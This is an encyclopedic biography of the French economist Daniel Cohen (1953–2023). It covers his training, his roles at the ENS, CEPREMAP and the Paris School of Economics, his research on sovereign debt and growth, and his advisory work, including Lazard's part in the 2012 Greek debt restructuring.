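# Daniel Cohen (1953–2023), French economist: career, research and public role

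## Training, posts and the institutions he helped build

Daniel Cohen (1953–2023) was a French economist who became known for his research on sovereign debt, the money that states owe. He taught at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a small and highly selective state college in Paris, and in 2006 he helped found the Paris School of Economics (PSE), a centre for research and graduate teaching. Many French people outside economics knew him from his books, his newspaper columns and the radio. He also advised governments and, from 2004, the bank Lazard.

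### A mathematician changes subject

Cohen was born in Tunis and grew up in Paris. He was admitted to both the ENS and the École polytechnique, the state engineering school, and chose the ENS. His colleague Alain Lipietz recalled that this was the rule at the time, in a tribute collected by the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), the council of economists that advises the French prime minister. Cohen studied at the ENS from 1973 to 1976 and left with the agrégation in mathematics.

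An agrégation is a competitive state examination for teaching posts. The one in mathematics recruits schoolteachers, while the one in economics, which Cohen passed in 1988, recruits university professors. Anne Perrot, who prepared for the economics examination with him, recalled in her tribute that they had to learn whole fields they knew nothing about, including economic history and the history of economic thought. They practised model lessons through a very hot summer. In the introductions they tried to imitate *Les Trente Glorieuses*, Jean Fourastié's short book on France's post-war boom, which they saw as the ideal of a historical story told for economists. Cohen's later books for the public read a lot like that, though Perrot doesn't draw the connection.

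*Hommage à Daniel Cohen (1953-2023)* (2023), a reading guide from the BnF, the French national library, attributes Cohen's move from mathematics to economics to the Yom Kippur War and the oil crisis, which hit in his first year at the ENS. He wanted to understand what they were doing to the world. Cohen similarly said that economics had at first been more a citizen's duty than a vocation, a remark from which France Culture took the title of a 2012 radio interview. Politics also played a part. Lipietz placed his starting point in *operaismo*, an Italian current of Marxism centred on factory workers, from which he drifted towards a humanist and pro-European socialism.

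The curriculum vitae on the Paris School of Economics' page *Daniel Cohen (1953-2023)* lists two doctorates in economics. He received a *troisième cycle* doctorate, the shorter research degree of the period, in 1979, and the *doctorat d'État*, the long thesis that traditionally completed a French academic's training, in 1986. In between, he was a visiting fellow at Harvard in 1981–82 and again in 1983–84; the Latin American debt crisis broke out between the two stays. According to BnF, he met Paul Krugman, Olivier Blanchard and Jeffrey Sachs there and acquired from them a taste for economics close to practical problems. At least two of these acquaintances lasted. Blanchard co-wrote a macroeconomics textbook with him that reached its eighth French edition in 2020, and Sachs gave a job to one of Cohen's students in Moscow in 1993.

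### The ENS department and his teaching

Cohen set up the economics department of the École normale supérieure (ENS) in the 1990s and directed it until 2021. He also taught introductory courses. An undated ENS course list includes two 24-hour introductions under his name, one to theories of growth and one to economic research.

Most descriptions of Cohen's teaching come from tributes, which tend to be favourable. The most vivid is by Camille Landais, now a professor at the London School of Economics, who wrote it for *Le Monde* three days after Cohen's death. Landais remembered a first seminar with five or six students in a small room. Cohen covered two thousand years of economic development in thirty minutes, then two centuries of economic theory in the next thirty, discussing Malthus and Schumpeter alongside Proust and jumping up from his chair to derive three equations on the board. Landais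 says he learned to start from questions and not to confine himself to a single method. Philippe Askenazy, Cohen's first doctoral student, likewise stressed how Cohen took on large contemporary questions. Askenazy was also a friend, and later edited two essay collections with him.

Duflo is a better witness in *Esther Duflo*, the autobiographical essay she wrote for the Nobel Foundation while Cohen was alive, which isn't all flattering. In June 1992, on admissions day at the ENS, Cohen was recruiting students for economics and persuaded her that it was the perfect discipline for a jack-of-all-trades. She found it "dreadfully boring" and in 1993 happily gave it up for a year in Moscow. Cohen hired her anyway for one of his projects, and got her a job in the team that Sachs had put together to advise the Russian finance ministry. There she saw how much influence economists had (and, she adds,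 how little they knew) and decided that she wanted their job. Thomas Piketty, then teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told her to go there for a doctorate, and a single lecture in development economics at MIT hooked her. The familiar claim that Cohen trained a Nobel laureate is therefore true only in a limited sense. He recruited her, put up with her and found her the right work at the right moment, but other people taught her the economics she became known for.

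Jean Tirole, the Toulouse economist and Nobel laureate, recalled that Cohen pushed his students to take their doctorates at universities in the English-speaking world. This helped their careers, but many of the best, including Landais and Duflo, left France. Bringing such people back became one of the purposes of PSE.

Cohen did not rebel against technical economics, although the BnF comes close to suggesting he did when it contrasts him with an academic economics confined to mathematical modelling. In an interview for Alternatives Economiques' *La science économique aujourd'hui* (2003), he agreed with the statistician and economist Edmond Malinvaud that economics has a strong identity, with its own authors and methods. He considered some problems purely economic, such as the theory of trade or the effectiveness of monetary policy. Others, such as work and leisure, economists had to share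 with sociologists or psychologists, and he thought economists had received far more from these exchanges than they had given. He also thought that data, where available, had replaced doctrine in settling questions.

### CEPREMAP and the London network

Cohen's other long attachment was to CEPREMAP, a research centre that links academic economists with the public administration. He arrived as a student, stayed as a researcher and directed it from 2005 until his death. According to the Paris School of Economics' *The CEPREMAP*, two older centres merged to form it in 1967 to inform French economic planning through research. Cohen's publisher, Albin Michel, wrongly credits him with creating it in *Daniel Cohen, l'économiste qui voulait changer le monde* (2024).

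In *Pour une histoire du CEPREMAP*, the historians Sergi and Cherrier (2025) describe CEPREMAP as having a wider intellectual range than its administrative origins suggest. In 1974 it began issuing working papers in English, a first for a French institution. It was one of the places where researchers developed regulation theory, a French school that studies how institutions stabilise capitalism for a time, and Dynare, software that central banks came to use to run a very different kind of model.

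Planning had long since faded when the centre took a new form on 1 January 2005. It kept its acronym but became the Centre pour la recherche économique et ses applications, with Cohen as director. It brings research to officials' attention and funds projects on questions that matter to them. Since 2018 it has also worked with the Institut des politiques publiques, a policy-evaluation institute attached to PSE, on an independent assessment of the French budget, which otherwise gets none. Cohen took the post although he had put economists' influence on the course of the world at close to zero in the 2003 interview, with the International Monetary Fund as the main exception.

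It is difficult to judge from outside how well he ran CEPREMAP. Sergi and Cherrier are certain that the centre was pivotal in French macroeconomics, but they consider its influence on policy still undocumented. France does not routinely preserve economists' archives, and their project to collect papers and interviews only began in 2025.

In London, Cohen worked with the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of mostly European economists that Richard Portes founded. He was co-director of its international macroeconomics programme and then research fellow between 1992 and 1999. The English version of his curriculum vitae lists him as "director" of the CEPR, which overstates his role. The European Central Bank's *Daniel Cohen* describes him more narrowly as a former programme director. Portes, who also worked with him on sovereign debt, wrote that the CEPR had benefited hugely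 from his commitment to Europe.

His distinctions included an award from the French economic association (1987), the title of economist of the year from *Le Nouvel Économiste* (1997), the Léon Faucher prize (2000), the Legion of Honour (2001) and two prizes for the best economics book (2000 and 2012).

### The Paris School of Economics

The Paris School of Economics (PSE) was meant to bring together the city's many economists, who were scattered across small laboratories with different parent bodies and were hard to recognise from abroad as a significant group. The regrouping began long before the school existed. According to PSE's *Institutional History*, a laboratory of the ENS merged in 1988 with one from the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school for the social sciences, to form DELTA, on the ENS's campus on the boulevard Jourdan. Other centres moved in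 beside it from 1998, including CEPREMAP in 2001, and several of them merged in 2005.

In interviews for the Paris School of Economics' *Lettre PSE* (2012), two of the founders explained why this was not enough. Piketty thought that the process had lost momentum by 2002 or 2003 and that the "institutional puzzle" was starting to do harm. Roger Guesnerie, the school's first president, wanted international visibility for researchers in units that were often too small, and extra money so that Paris could compete for foreign recruits. He also wanted lasting ties between economics and the other social sciences. But no official he approached had a workable formula until the prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, called for a French equivalent of the London School of Economics.

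The Paris School of Economics (PSE) was set up as a new kind of foundation, which a law of April 2006 had made possible. Public institutions could create one together, and it could take both private and public money. PSE had six founding members: the ENS, the EHESS, the University of Paris 1, the École des Ponts (an engineering school), and the national research bodies for science (CNRS) and agriculture (INRA). A decree created the school on 21 December 2006. Some accounts date it to 2007, which its own *History of PSE* gives as the year of its inauguration.

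According to the school's current history, it was created "at the initiative of" Cohen and Piketty. Guesnerie called Piketty's energy, "but also" Cohen's, decisive, at a time when everyone involved was alive and could have contradicted him. Piketty ran the preparatory association, became the first director and gave up almost three years of research before he resigned in 2007. Cohen seems to have been more of a persuader. According to Lipietz, the finance minister Bruno Le Maire said at the funeral that Cohen had come to ask him to fund the school, promising a showcase for French research and "the first critical force" against the minister's own policies. The story is second-hand but consistent with that role. École des Ponts ParisTech's *Décès de l'économiste Daniel Cohen* (2023) calls him one of the makers of the school, which is about right. He was its vice-president from 2007 to 2014 and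 its president (chairman of its board) from 2021 until he died.

By 2012 the Paris School of Economics ranked itself twentieth in the world and fifth outside the United States. This was partly because six institutions had agreed on a common signature in 2009. The ranking adds up the work of everyone who signs with an institution's name, so the change raised the school's total without any improvement in the research. The hiring figures are better evidence of success. By the end of 2016, according to the school's *A unified and more visible community*, it had hired 37 researchers from outside its founding institutions, including 18 foreigners and 10 economists returning to France.

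### Who paid, and whether it mattered

Most of the founding money was public. The Paris School of Economics' *New human, financial and building resources* puts the state's initial endowment at 20.3 million euros and private sponsors' contributions at 3.7 million, about 15 per cent of the total. The sponsors included the insurer AXA, the brokerage Exane, the asset manager Boussard & Gavaudan and an American foundation set up for the school. Piketty had insisted that most of the endowment could not be spent, so that the school would live off the income, around a million euros a year. Research chairs, some funded by companies such as Air France and Total and others by public bodies such as the Banque de France, brought in another 1.5 million a year. The region, the state and the city of Paris paid the 49 million euros for the new building on the Jourdan campus, which opened in 2017.

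The journalist Laurent Mauduit saw this kind of private funding as a serious threat to the French university. His book *Les imposteurs de l'économie* (2012) argues that banks and large companies were buying influence over what economists study and whom the new schools hire. His main target was the Toulouse School of Economics. By his figures, as reported in Next Finance's *The impostors of the economy*, the school received 6.825 million euros from private sources in 2010 and 7.5 million from the state, so nearly half its money was private. He also compared the 33.4 million euros of private funding that Toulouse expected for 2007–2012 with 2.375 million for PSE. He attributed the gap to ideology, arguing that companies gave less to PSE because its researchers were less friendly to free markets.

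Yann Olivier, who reviewed the book for Next Finance, objected that these two numbers don't measure the same thing. The Toulouse figure is an amount expected over several years, while the Paris figure is a sum actually obtained in 2007. He is right, and the difference matters. The Toulouse figure is fourteen times the Paris one, but spread over six years it comes to about 5.6 million a year, a little over twice the Paris sum. That comparison may understate the gap if the 2007 money was a one-off gift to the endowment. Toulouse very probably did raise much more from business, but the figures are not evidence that companies were choosing by ideology.

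The claim about hiring is the most serious, but Olivier found only one example in the book, an economist whom Toulouse recruited from the International Monetary Fund. The case against PSE is weaker still, and Mauduit himself presented the Paris school as a contrast to Toulouse when he republished extracts on Mediapart. Donors could still have had a less visible influence through the choice of subjects for chairs. PSE's research contracts guarantee researchers' freedom to publish. In 2012, the year the book came out, the school also adopted an ethics charter that requires them to declare outside income and positions, which helps outsiders look for bias but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

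### Death and succession

Cohen died on Sunday 20 August 2023. The BnF gives 21 August, but its reading list includes a notice from the French presidency dated the 20th, and the Paris School of Economics (2023) also gave the 20th in a statement issued the next day. Claudia Senik, who had been his deputy, took over CEPREMAP. Duflo became president of PSE in 2024.

His last book, *Une brève histoire de l'économie*, came out after his death, in time for a memorial evening on 29 January 2024 in the PSE lecture hall now named after him. There the ENS and PSE presented plans for a thesis prize and a Daniel Cohen Chair. The chair would be the first permanent professorial chair at the ENS, according to the ENS Foundation's *Tribute to Daniel Cohen, eminent economist and ENS professor* (2024). Duflo was to lead the committee that chooses its holder.

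## Research on sovereign debt and growth

Cohen's research on the debts of developing countries began with the question of why these countries pay. Creditors of a failed company can go to court, seize what it owns and sell it, but no court can do that to a state. In 1982 the banks that had lent to Latin America could have recovered very little from a government that refused to pay, but most governments kept paying through years in which income per head fell.

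### The Cohen–Sachs model

In *Growth and External Debt Under Risk of Debt Repudiation* (1985), Cohen and Sachs looked for the most that lenders can safely lend to a country that might refuse to repay. They built on Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz's 1981 idea that a country repays as long as repudiation, an open refusal to pay, would hurt it more than paying. In Cohen and Sachs's model, the country also invests and grows, so its growth and the amount it can borrow depend on each other.

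In the model, output is proportional to capital, Q = a × K, where Q is GDP, K is the stock of capital and a is a constant. The government is impatient and wants to borrow. If it repudiates its debt, it can never borrow abroad again and permanently loses a fixed fraction of output, for instance because trade becomes harder. Lenders know exactly how much these penalties would hurt the government. They never lend so much that it would be better off repudiating, so the government never defaults.

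The limit on how much a country can borrow is hard to find because the reasoning is circular. One reason to repay today is the prospect of new loans tomorrow, but tomorrow's lenders will lend only if they expect the country to have reason to repay them too. Cohen and Sachs solved this by working backwards from an imaginary final year. With no future loans to hope for, the country repays in that year only if debt plus interest is no more than the output it would lose by defaulting. Lenders in the year before know that limit and can derive their own from it, and so on back. When there is no final year, debt may not exceed h × K, a fixed multiple of capital. The multiple h is higher if capital is productive, the government patient or the loss of output severe, and lower if interest rates are high.

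In Cohen and Sachs's model, a country that starts without debt grows in two stages. At first it borrows as much as it wants and grows fast, though more slowly each year, while its debt rises faster than its GDP. After a finite time it reaches its borrowing limit, and from then on debt and GDP grow at the same rate, n. This rate is lower than the country's earlier growth rate and lower than the rate it could have sustained had it been able to promise never to repudiate its debt. Cohen and Sachs proved that no contract can prevent this slowdown as long as the country remains free to repudiate.

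Once it is at the limit, the country never pays all the interest on its debt, D. At an interest rate r, it owes r × D each year, but lenders let the debt grow by n × D, so the net payment is:

(r − n) × D

If a country has a debt of 50 per cent of GDP, an interest rate of 8 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, it owes interest of 4 per cent of GDP. It pays (0.08 − 0.03) × 50 = 2.5 per cent, and lenders advance the other 1.5 per cent as new debt. The debt then grows by 3 per cent, the same rate as GDP, so it stays at 50 per cent of GDP.

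The lenders lose nothing by accepting the smaller payment. A stream of payments that starts at 2.5 and grows by 3 per cent a year, discounted at 8 per cent, is worth 2.5 / 0.05 = 50, the whole debt. If the lenders insisted on the full 4 per cent, the country would default, because at the limit it has nothing to gain from paying more.

Cohen and Sachs also examined a proposal by some analysts that the country pay a fixed share of its GDP each year. A country at its borrowing limit already does this, but it has an incentive to grow because new loans depend on growth. Under the proposed scheme, growth would instead increase its payments, so it would invest less, and the lenders would either provoke a default or fail to recover their money.

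The model explains the form of repayment better than it predicts how much a country can borrow. In one set of calculations, with an interest rate of 10 per cent, a penalty of a tenth of output supported a debt of 95 per cent of national product, and a penalty of four-tenths supported 455 per cent. Mexico's debt was only about 52 per cent of GDP in 1982. Real lenders face uncertainty, which the model leaves out, and real penalties may be smaller. Lending in the model also depends almost entirely on the size of the output penalty. If that penalty is zero, the country grows as if it had no access to foreign loans, so the threat of never lending again is not enough by itself to make lending safe.

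### What the debtors paid in the 1980s

In *The Debt Crisis*, Cohen (1992) measured how much creditors had recovered from 20 large debtors. He added up each country's net payments (what it paid less what it received in new loans) from 1983 to 1989, discounted them to 1982 at the London interbank interest rate, and divided the total by the country's outstanding debt in 1982.

Six of the 20 countries, including Mexico and Brazil, had repaid a substantial part of their debt. Others had mostly changed creditors. Morocco's net payments came to about 1 per cent of its total debt but 52 per cent of its debt to commercial banks, because the World Bank and other official institutions were lending it money while the banks were withdrawing theirs.

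Cohen calculated that by 1989 creditors had recovered 27 per cent of the 1982 debt of the middle-income countries that the World Bank classed as severely indebted. Adding the remaining debt at its secondary-market price (what buyers would pay for it) brought the figure to 58 per cent, about 40 per cent short of full repayment. The countries' debt had risen by 41 per cent between 1980 and 1982, and Cohen concluded that the 1980 level "would have been just right". Two-thirds of the new borrowing in 1981 and 1982 had gone on rising interest bills. Commercial banks had done better than creditors as a whole, recovering 45 per cent in payments and 77 per cent including the resale value of the remaining debt.

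Jeremy Bulow of Stanford, who commented on the paper, thought Cohen had understated the banks' losses. He argued that measuring in dollars distorted the results when exchange rates moved, and calculated by his own method that the banks had lost over 30 per cent of their money between the end of 1981 and the end of 1990. Cohen's average implies a loss of 23 per cent, which is not very far from Bulow's figure, and Bulow was counting all developing countries over a longer period. The two disagreed more about how serious the losses were. Bulow pointed out that banks typically hold capital of less than a tenth of their assets, so a loss of this size on a large loan book is dangerous.

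The severely indebted countries were paying about 3 per cent of GDP a year. Cohen doubted that they paid to protect their reputation. In the 1930s Argentina had paid faithfully but lost access to foreign loans along with its neighbours, and countries that defaulted early seem to have grown faster. Herschel Grossman objected that lenders may have excused defaults because of the world depression, in which case the period is little guide to how they would punish a country that simply refused to pay. Cohen also found no clear evidence of major trade sanctions in the 1930s. He thought countries mainly feared losing trade credit, the short-term loans that pay for imports.

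To estimate this, Cohen supposed that a defaulting country would have to pay for four months of imports up front. With imports at 30 per cent of GDP, this is a one-off loss of 10 per cent of GDP. He also assumed that governments value next year's income at 85 per cent of this year's. On those figures, it is worth paying about 1.5 per cent of GDP a year to avoid the loss, half of what the countries actually paid. Bill English objected that 85 per cent is low. The choice does matter, since at 95 per cent Cohen's formula gives only about 0.5 per cent of GDP. But English also thought the penalties for default were heavier than Cohen assumed, which would raise the estimate. Cohen suggested that a more lasting disruption of trade might account for the rest of the payments. Trade credit is therefore a partial answer to the puzzle, and how much it explains depends on assumptions that nobody had measured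 well.

In the paper, Cohen also estimated how much the crisis had slowed growth. He compared growth rates across countries in four periods between 1960 and 1987, allowing for investment, schooling and the terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to its imports). In the 1980s the large debtors grew 4.9 percentage points a year more slowly than countries without large debts had grown before. A worldwide slowdown accounted for 2.5 points of the gap, and a weakness these countries already had before the crisis accounted for 0.5. Worse terms of trade accounted for 0.8 and a further fall in investment for 0.2. That left 0.9 points unexplained, which the debt crisis may have caused.

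Cohen then tried to explain the unexplained part by the size of the debt, payments abroad, taxes, government spending, imports and inflation. With all six in the equation, none was statistically significant and the unexplained part grew slightly. Michael Gavin thought this search was misdirected, since the crisis could have done its damage through investment and the terms of trade, which Cohen had counted separately. Gavin noted that investment in Mexico fell from 27 per cent of GDP in 1981 to 16 per cent in 1982. Cohen accepted the point in principle but thought the effect small. The 0.9 is best read as what remains after accounting for these other channels, not as the full effect of the crisis.

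### Debt overhang and crowding out

Many economists thought the damage was larger and came from the debt itself. Krugman (1988), in *Financing vs. Forgiving a Debt Overhang*, defined a debt overhang as an inherited debt so large that creditors do not confidently expect to be repaid in full. He took from Sachs the argument that such a debt weakens a country's incentive to invest and reform. Suppose a country owes 100 and can pay 80 if it invests and reforms, but only 50 if it doesn't. If the creditors claim the full 100, they will take everything the effort yields, so the government has no reason to make it and they get 50. If they cut the claim to 70, the country can keep 10 by making the effort. If that is enough to persuade it, the creditors get 70, so forgiving part of the debt can make both sides better off. Krugman also noted that creditors who forgive too early give up the chance of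 full repayment if the country gets lucky.

The pattern across countries fits this view. Sachs compared eight debtors between 1980 and 1985 and found the heaviest debts, relative to exports, in Latin America and the Philippines, where growth was low. Indonesia and South Korea had lighter debts and grew well. Aguiar and Amador (2009), in *The Political Economy of Sovereign Debt Overhang*, similarly found that developing countries that grew relatively fast were reducing their governments' foreign liabilities and building up reserves, while those that piled up foreign liabilities tended to stagnate. This contradicts the textbook prediction that poor countries grow faster by importing capital. However, neither comparison shows which way the causation runs, since fast growth makes debts easier to pay off and a stagnating country's debt ratio rises even if it borrows nothing.

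*Low Investment and Large LDC Debt in the 1980's* (Cohen, 1993) tried to separate how the size of a less developed country's (LDC's) debt affected investment from how its payments to foreign creditors did. Cohen estimated how much each country would have invested under "financial autarky", with only its own savings to draw on. If a large debt acted as a tax on investment, heavily indebted countries should have invested less than this. They did not, and a large debt did not by itself predict low investment. But in countries that had rescheduled their debts, each 1 per cent of GDP paid abroad cut domestic investment by 0.3 per cent of GDP, because money sent to creditors was no longer available at home, an effect known as crowding out.

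Cohen found the same figure of 0.3 for the 1960s, when money was flowing the other way. *Slow Growth and Large LDC Debt in the Eighties* (1991), an earlier version of the study, had also derived it from a theoretical model. These results make the figure hard to dismiss as a quirk of the crisis years. The figure also implies that foreign loans had never done much for investment. By the estimates in the 1992 paper, a country that borrowed 6 per cent of GDP a year would raise its investment by about 2 per cent of GDP and its growth by only 0.4 percentage points.

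The disagreement matters for debt relief. If the size of the debt discourages investment, cancelling claims that nobody expects to collect should help at once. If the payments discourage it, relief helps only when it reduces the money leaving the country. The same point applies to the later debt relief for poor countries.

Cohen saw a case for writing some debts down. Using market prices from 1989, he estimated what Krugman called the "debt relief Laffer curve", on which a debt can become so large that cutting it increases what creditors can expect to receive. The turning point came at a price of 32 cents on the dollar, close to the average for middle-income debtors, although he could place very few countries beyond it with confidence. At that price, halving the debt would have raised the price of the remainder to 57 cents. The creditors' claims would have fallen in value from 32 to 28.5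 cents per dollar originally owed, a loss of 3.5 cents. For a country whose debt equalled its GDP, that would have been 3.5 per cent of GDP, compared with the cost of about 5.5 per cent of GDP that Cohen attributed to six years of crisis in the rescheduling countries. He cautioned against taking these numbers at face value, but thought a buy-back at the right price would clearly have been worthwhile.

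Sule Özler, the other discussant, wondered why settling the debt was so important if neither the debt nor the payments explained the slowdown. Cohen's best answer was that rescheduling itself does harm, whatever the size of the debt, because it destroys confidence and drives capital abroad. This is plausible, but his regressions showed only that rescheduling countries grew slowly, and he had not observed the mechanism he proposed. Özler also doubted that banks could be held to a price agreed years in advance, as Cohen's buy-back plan required.

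Cohen's evidence on investment is stronger than the simple correlations because he compared the debtors with a benchmark and measured debt and payments separately. But even if Mexico had gone from borrowing 5 per cent of GDP to paying out 5 per cent, his estimate would account for a fall in investment of only 3 points, and the actual fall was 11.

Later theory suggests that the link between debt and investment is not simple cause and effect. In *Investment Cycles and Sovereign Debt Overhang*, Aguiar, Amador and Gopinath (2009) modelled a government that cannot commit to leaving investors' profits alone. Investment is low when government debt is high, as Krugman and Sachs would expect. But in the model, debt relief cannot change the long-run level of investment, because the government still cannot keep its promises, and relief never benefits one side without hurting the other. If the government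 is more impatient than the market, capital rises and falls indefinitely without ever reaching its efficient level.

### Schooling and self-fulfilling crises

In 1992 Cohen used secondary-school enrolment as a measure of investment in skills, but enrolment counts current pupils and not the schooling of people already at work. He and Marcelo Soto addressed this weakness in *Growth and Education: Good Data, Good Results* (2007). They compiled new figures for average years of schooling across countries from 1960 to 2000, using surveys that classified education consistently over time and making more use of information by age group. Earlier researchers had often failed to find that countries that added schooling grew faster. Cohen and Soto found a significant link with the better data, which suggests that measurement error had hidden it.

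His later research on debt examined a different worry, that lenders' fear of a crisis can cause one. In *Endogenous Debt Crises*, Cohen and Villemot (2015) showed that in their model such a self-fulfilling crisis is possible only if a crisis damages the economy. Suppose that a default would cost a country 10 in a bad year, so that it will repay up to 10. Lenders who expect repayment ask for 8, and the country pays. Lenders who expect a default in bad years, which come one time in four, must ask for 10.7 to break even. The country will then default in a bad year, so either expectation proves correct.

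To see how often this happens, they studied 97 developing countries with access to private lenders between 1970 and 2004. They counted a country as in distress if it obtained relief from the Paris Club of creditor governments, fell well behind on its payments or needed large support from the International Monetary Fund. This gave 70 episodes of distress and 223 normal periods. Because the debt ratio, growth and the likelihood of a crisis all affect one another, they estimated the equations for all three together. They classed a crisis as self-fulfilling if it would not have happened had the debt ratio stayed on its pre-crisis path.

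Only 6 to 12 per cent of crises met this test, depending on the method. About another 12 per cent reflected what they called "Panglossian" borrowing, after Voltaire's optimist. A government deep in debt knows that it will default if things go badly, so it is rational from its point of view, though reckless, to plan only for good outcomes and borrow more.

The low share of self-fulfilling crises depends partly on the definition. Cohen and Villemot excluded pure liquidity panics, in which each lender refuses to lend because the others do, arguing on theoretical grounds that lenders can avoid them by making their offers conditional on one another's. In practice, lenders may not manage this. The main sample also omits Argentina's 2001 default because the country had not gone three years without a crisis beforehand. The study covers developing countries, so it offers no direct evidence on the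 Greek restructuring. It does give good reason to doubt that panic alone caused most debt crises in the countries it covers.

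## Advising governments and Lazard while commenting in the press

Cohen began advising on debt while he was still working on the theory of why countries repay it. According to BnF, he was a consultant to the United Nations in 1983, to the World Bank from 1984 to 1997 and to Bolivia in 1985. He and Sachs also published their model of sovereign borrowing in 1985. Sachs was in Bolivia too, helping a new government end one of the worst hyperinflations of the century.

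### The prime minister's council

In 1997 Cohen became a founding member of the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), which a new left-wing government set up within weeks of its election. Hélène de Largentaye, then the council's secretary general, recalled in its tributes to Cohen that he and the bank economist Patrick Artus wrote its second report in a few weeks that summer. The report, *Le partage de la valeur ajoutée*, came out in September. Value added is what remains of a firm's sales after it has paid its suppliers, and it is divided mainly between wages and profits. Askenazy described the report as a study of the mechanisms behind this division, which he considers one of the main keys to inequality. Cohen's later report on the "new economy" examined the consequences of building an economy on digital technologies.

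Askenazy, a friend of Cohen's, believes these two reports alone persuaded politicians to keep the council going. That probably overstates their influence, but the council did outlive the government that created it. The Paris School of Economics also lists a 2003 report on debt crises, which Cohen wrote with Portes, and a 2006 report on development aid.

Cohen left the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE) in 2012, when the prime minister wanted new members. The economist Agnès Bénassy-Quéré had to tell him and was surprised that he was enthusiastic about a younger council with more women. He worked with the CAE again in 2021, co-writing a note on how the French were living through the pandemic.

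Cohen also advised politicians who were out of government. In a 2012 article on ZNetwork, the journalist Renaud Lambert called him an adviser to Martine Aubry, the leader of the Socialist Party. Lipietz recalled that Cohen later advised the Green politician Yannick Jadot in his campaign.

### What debt relief for the poorest countries was worth

Emmanuelle Auriol, a Toulouse economist, credited Cohen with helping the World Bank develop its relief scheme for heavily indebted poor countries (HIPC). The member governments of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund agreed to the scheme in the autumn of 1996, near the end of Cohen's consultancy. Earlier relief had mostly postponed the problem. The economist Bernhard Gunter noted that 37 low-income countries had rescheduled debts with the Paris Club over two decades, and fewer than a quarter had been able to stop.

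The scheme was for poor countries whose debt would remain unsustainable even after this traditional relief. The main test was the ratio of the present value of a country's future debt payments to its annual exports, and the original ceiling was between 200 and 250 per cent. A country with annual exports of 1 billion dollars and future debt payments with a present value of 3 billion would have a ratio of 300 per cent. Creditors would have to cancel between 0.5 and 1 billion to bring it down to the ceiling.

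In *The HIPC Initiative*, Cohen argued that such figures greatly exaggerate what creditors give up. If a country owes 100 but will probably pay only 10, cancelling the debt costs the creditors 10 and saves the country 10. He estimated that the scheme's debt relief was worth about a tenth of its face value, so a headline figure of $1 billion would be worth around $100 million.

Cohen drew a comparison with the Brady deals, in which banks exchanged their loans to middle-income countries for new bonds from 1989 onwards. Those loans had a market price, so both sides could see what a write-down was worth. The debts of the poorest countries were rarely traded, so Cohen estimated their value from the experience of middle-income debtors in the 1980s, allowing for arrears, rescheduling and "constrained" refinancing, meaning new loans that creditors make because they would otherwise not get paid.

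The principle is sound, but the factor of ten is less certain. Commercial banks held much of the middle-income debt, whereas poor countries owed most of theirs to governments and international institutions, which may be repaid more reliably or less reliably than banks. Cohen had found little sign that relief encourages investment, as supporters of the debt-overhang argument claim, so he had reason to judge relief by the cash it saved. By that measure, a donor that counts cancelled debt at face value and cuts its other aid to match leaves the country worse off.

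### Lazard and the Greek restructuring

Cohen began advising Lazard on sovereign debt in 2004. Matthieu Pigasse, who ran the bank's work for governments, told Egypt Independent that the bank had always refused to advise creditors. *Greece's Lazard banker unlocks deals over secret meetings* (Chassany and Westbrook, 2012) described a small team under Michèle Lamarche that had worked for Iraq, Argentina and the Ivory Coast, among others. Cohen travelled with Lamarche to meet officials in Mauritania and took part in the Greek talks.

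Greece hired Lazard in the spring of 2010. The bank confirmed this in early May in a statement reported by the news agency MNI, adding that a restructuring of Greek debt "has never been an option". Institutional Investor reported that in July 2011 Pigasse was advising the finance minister, Evangelos Venizelos, on an agreement with the banks. By the end of that year, Greece and its private creditors were trying to halve the 206 billion euros it owed them, but the talks had stalled with a bond payment approaching.

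On a Saturday morning in December 2011, Lamarche, Pigasse and Cohen secretly met Jean Lemierre, a negotiator for the creditors, in Paris. According to Chassany and Westbrook's sources, the meeting lasted thirty minutes and produced the proposal that restarted the talks. The other euro countries had agreed to lend Greece 30 billion euros to make a bond exchange more attractive. The creditors wanted to invest this money in securities that would guarantee repayment of their new bonds, but Greece thought that too expensive. Under the proposal, the creditors would receive the money directly, and their new bonds would rank equally with the loans from the euro countries.

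In the final deal, creditors received new Greek bonds with a face value of 31.5 euros for every 100 euros of old bonds, instead of the 50 in the earlier plan, plus notes from the European rescue fund worth about 15 euros (30 billion divided by 206 billion). They lost a little over half of the face value. The new bonds and the euro countries' loan shared a paying agent, and a default on the bonds would automatically trigger a default on the loan. Lamarche said that public creditors had never before accepted such a link.

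The tie explains why creditors might accept a smaller bond. Greece could no longer stop paying them without damaging its relations with the governments that were supporting it financially. In the Cohen–Sachs model, a country's promise is worth more when breaking it would do the country more harm, and this clause increased the harm. The account credits the meeting as a whole, so it is unclear whether Cohen himself suggested the clause.

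According to *Greece in Largest Ever Sovereign Debt Restructuring and Largest Ever Bond Exchange* (2012), by Cleary Gottlieb, Greece's law firm in the deal, creditors had exchanged about 97 per cent of the bonds by 25 April 2012. The percentage overstates how willing the creditors were, because Greece had passed a law in February that let a large majority of bondholders bind the rest. After allowing for the 30 billion euros Greece borrowed to pay for the exchange, its debt fell by a little under 110 billion euros.

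The Greek government reported in March 2012 that Lazard would earn up to 25 million euros for two years' work. *Greece Discloses Fees Paid to Cleary During Sovereign Debt Crisis* (Baxter, 2012) gave the same amount as nearly 33 million dollars. Neither account gives Cohen's share. The fee rose with the size of the debt reduction and the number of creditors who took part, so Lazard had a financial interest in a deep cut that creditors would accept.

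Despite the deal, a new radical-left government was seeking another restructuring in February 2015, with Lazard advising it free of charge, according to Protothema's *Lazard working … pro bono, govt claims* (2015).

### The argument for European solidarity

While Lazard was working for Greece, Cohen argued publicly that the euro area should protect countries like it. He explained his reasoning at a conference in Paris on 20 September 2010, whose proceedings are in the Centre d'analyse stratégique's *La France et l'Europe face à la crise économique*. He said governments had at first avoided the mistakes of the 1930s by rescuing banks, letting deficits grow and keeping trade open, but the Greek crisis had frightened them into cutting spending too early. He compared the credit-rating agencies to the gold standard, which had forced governments between the wars into policies that made the slump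 worse.

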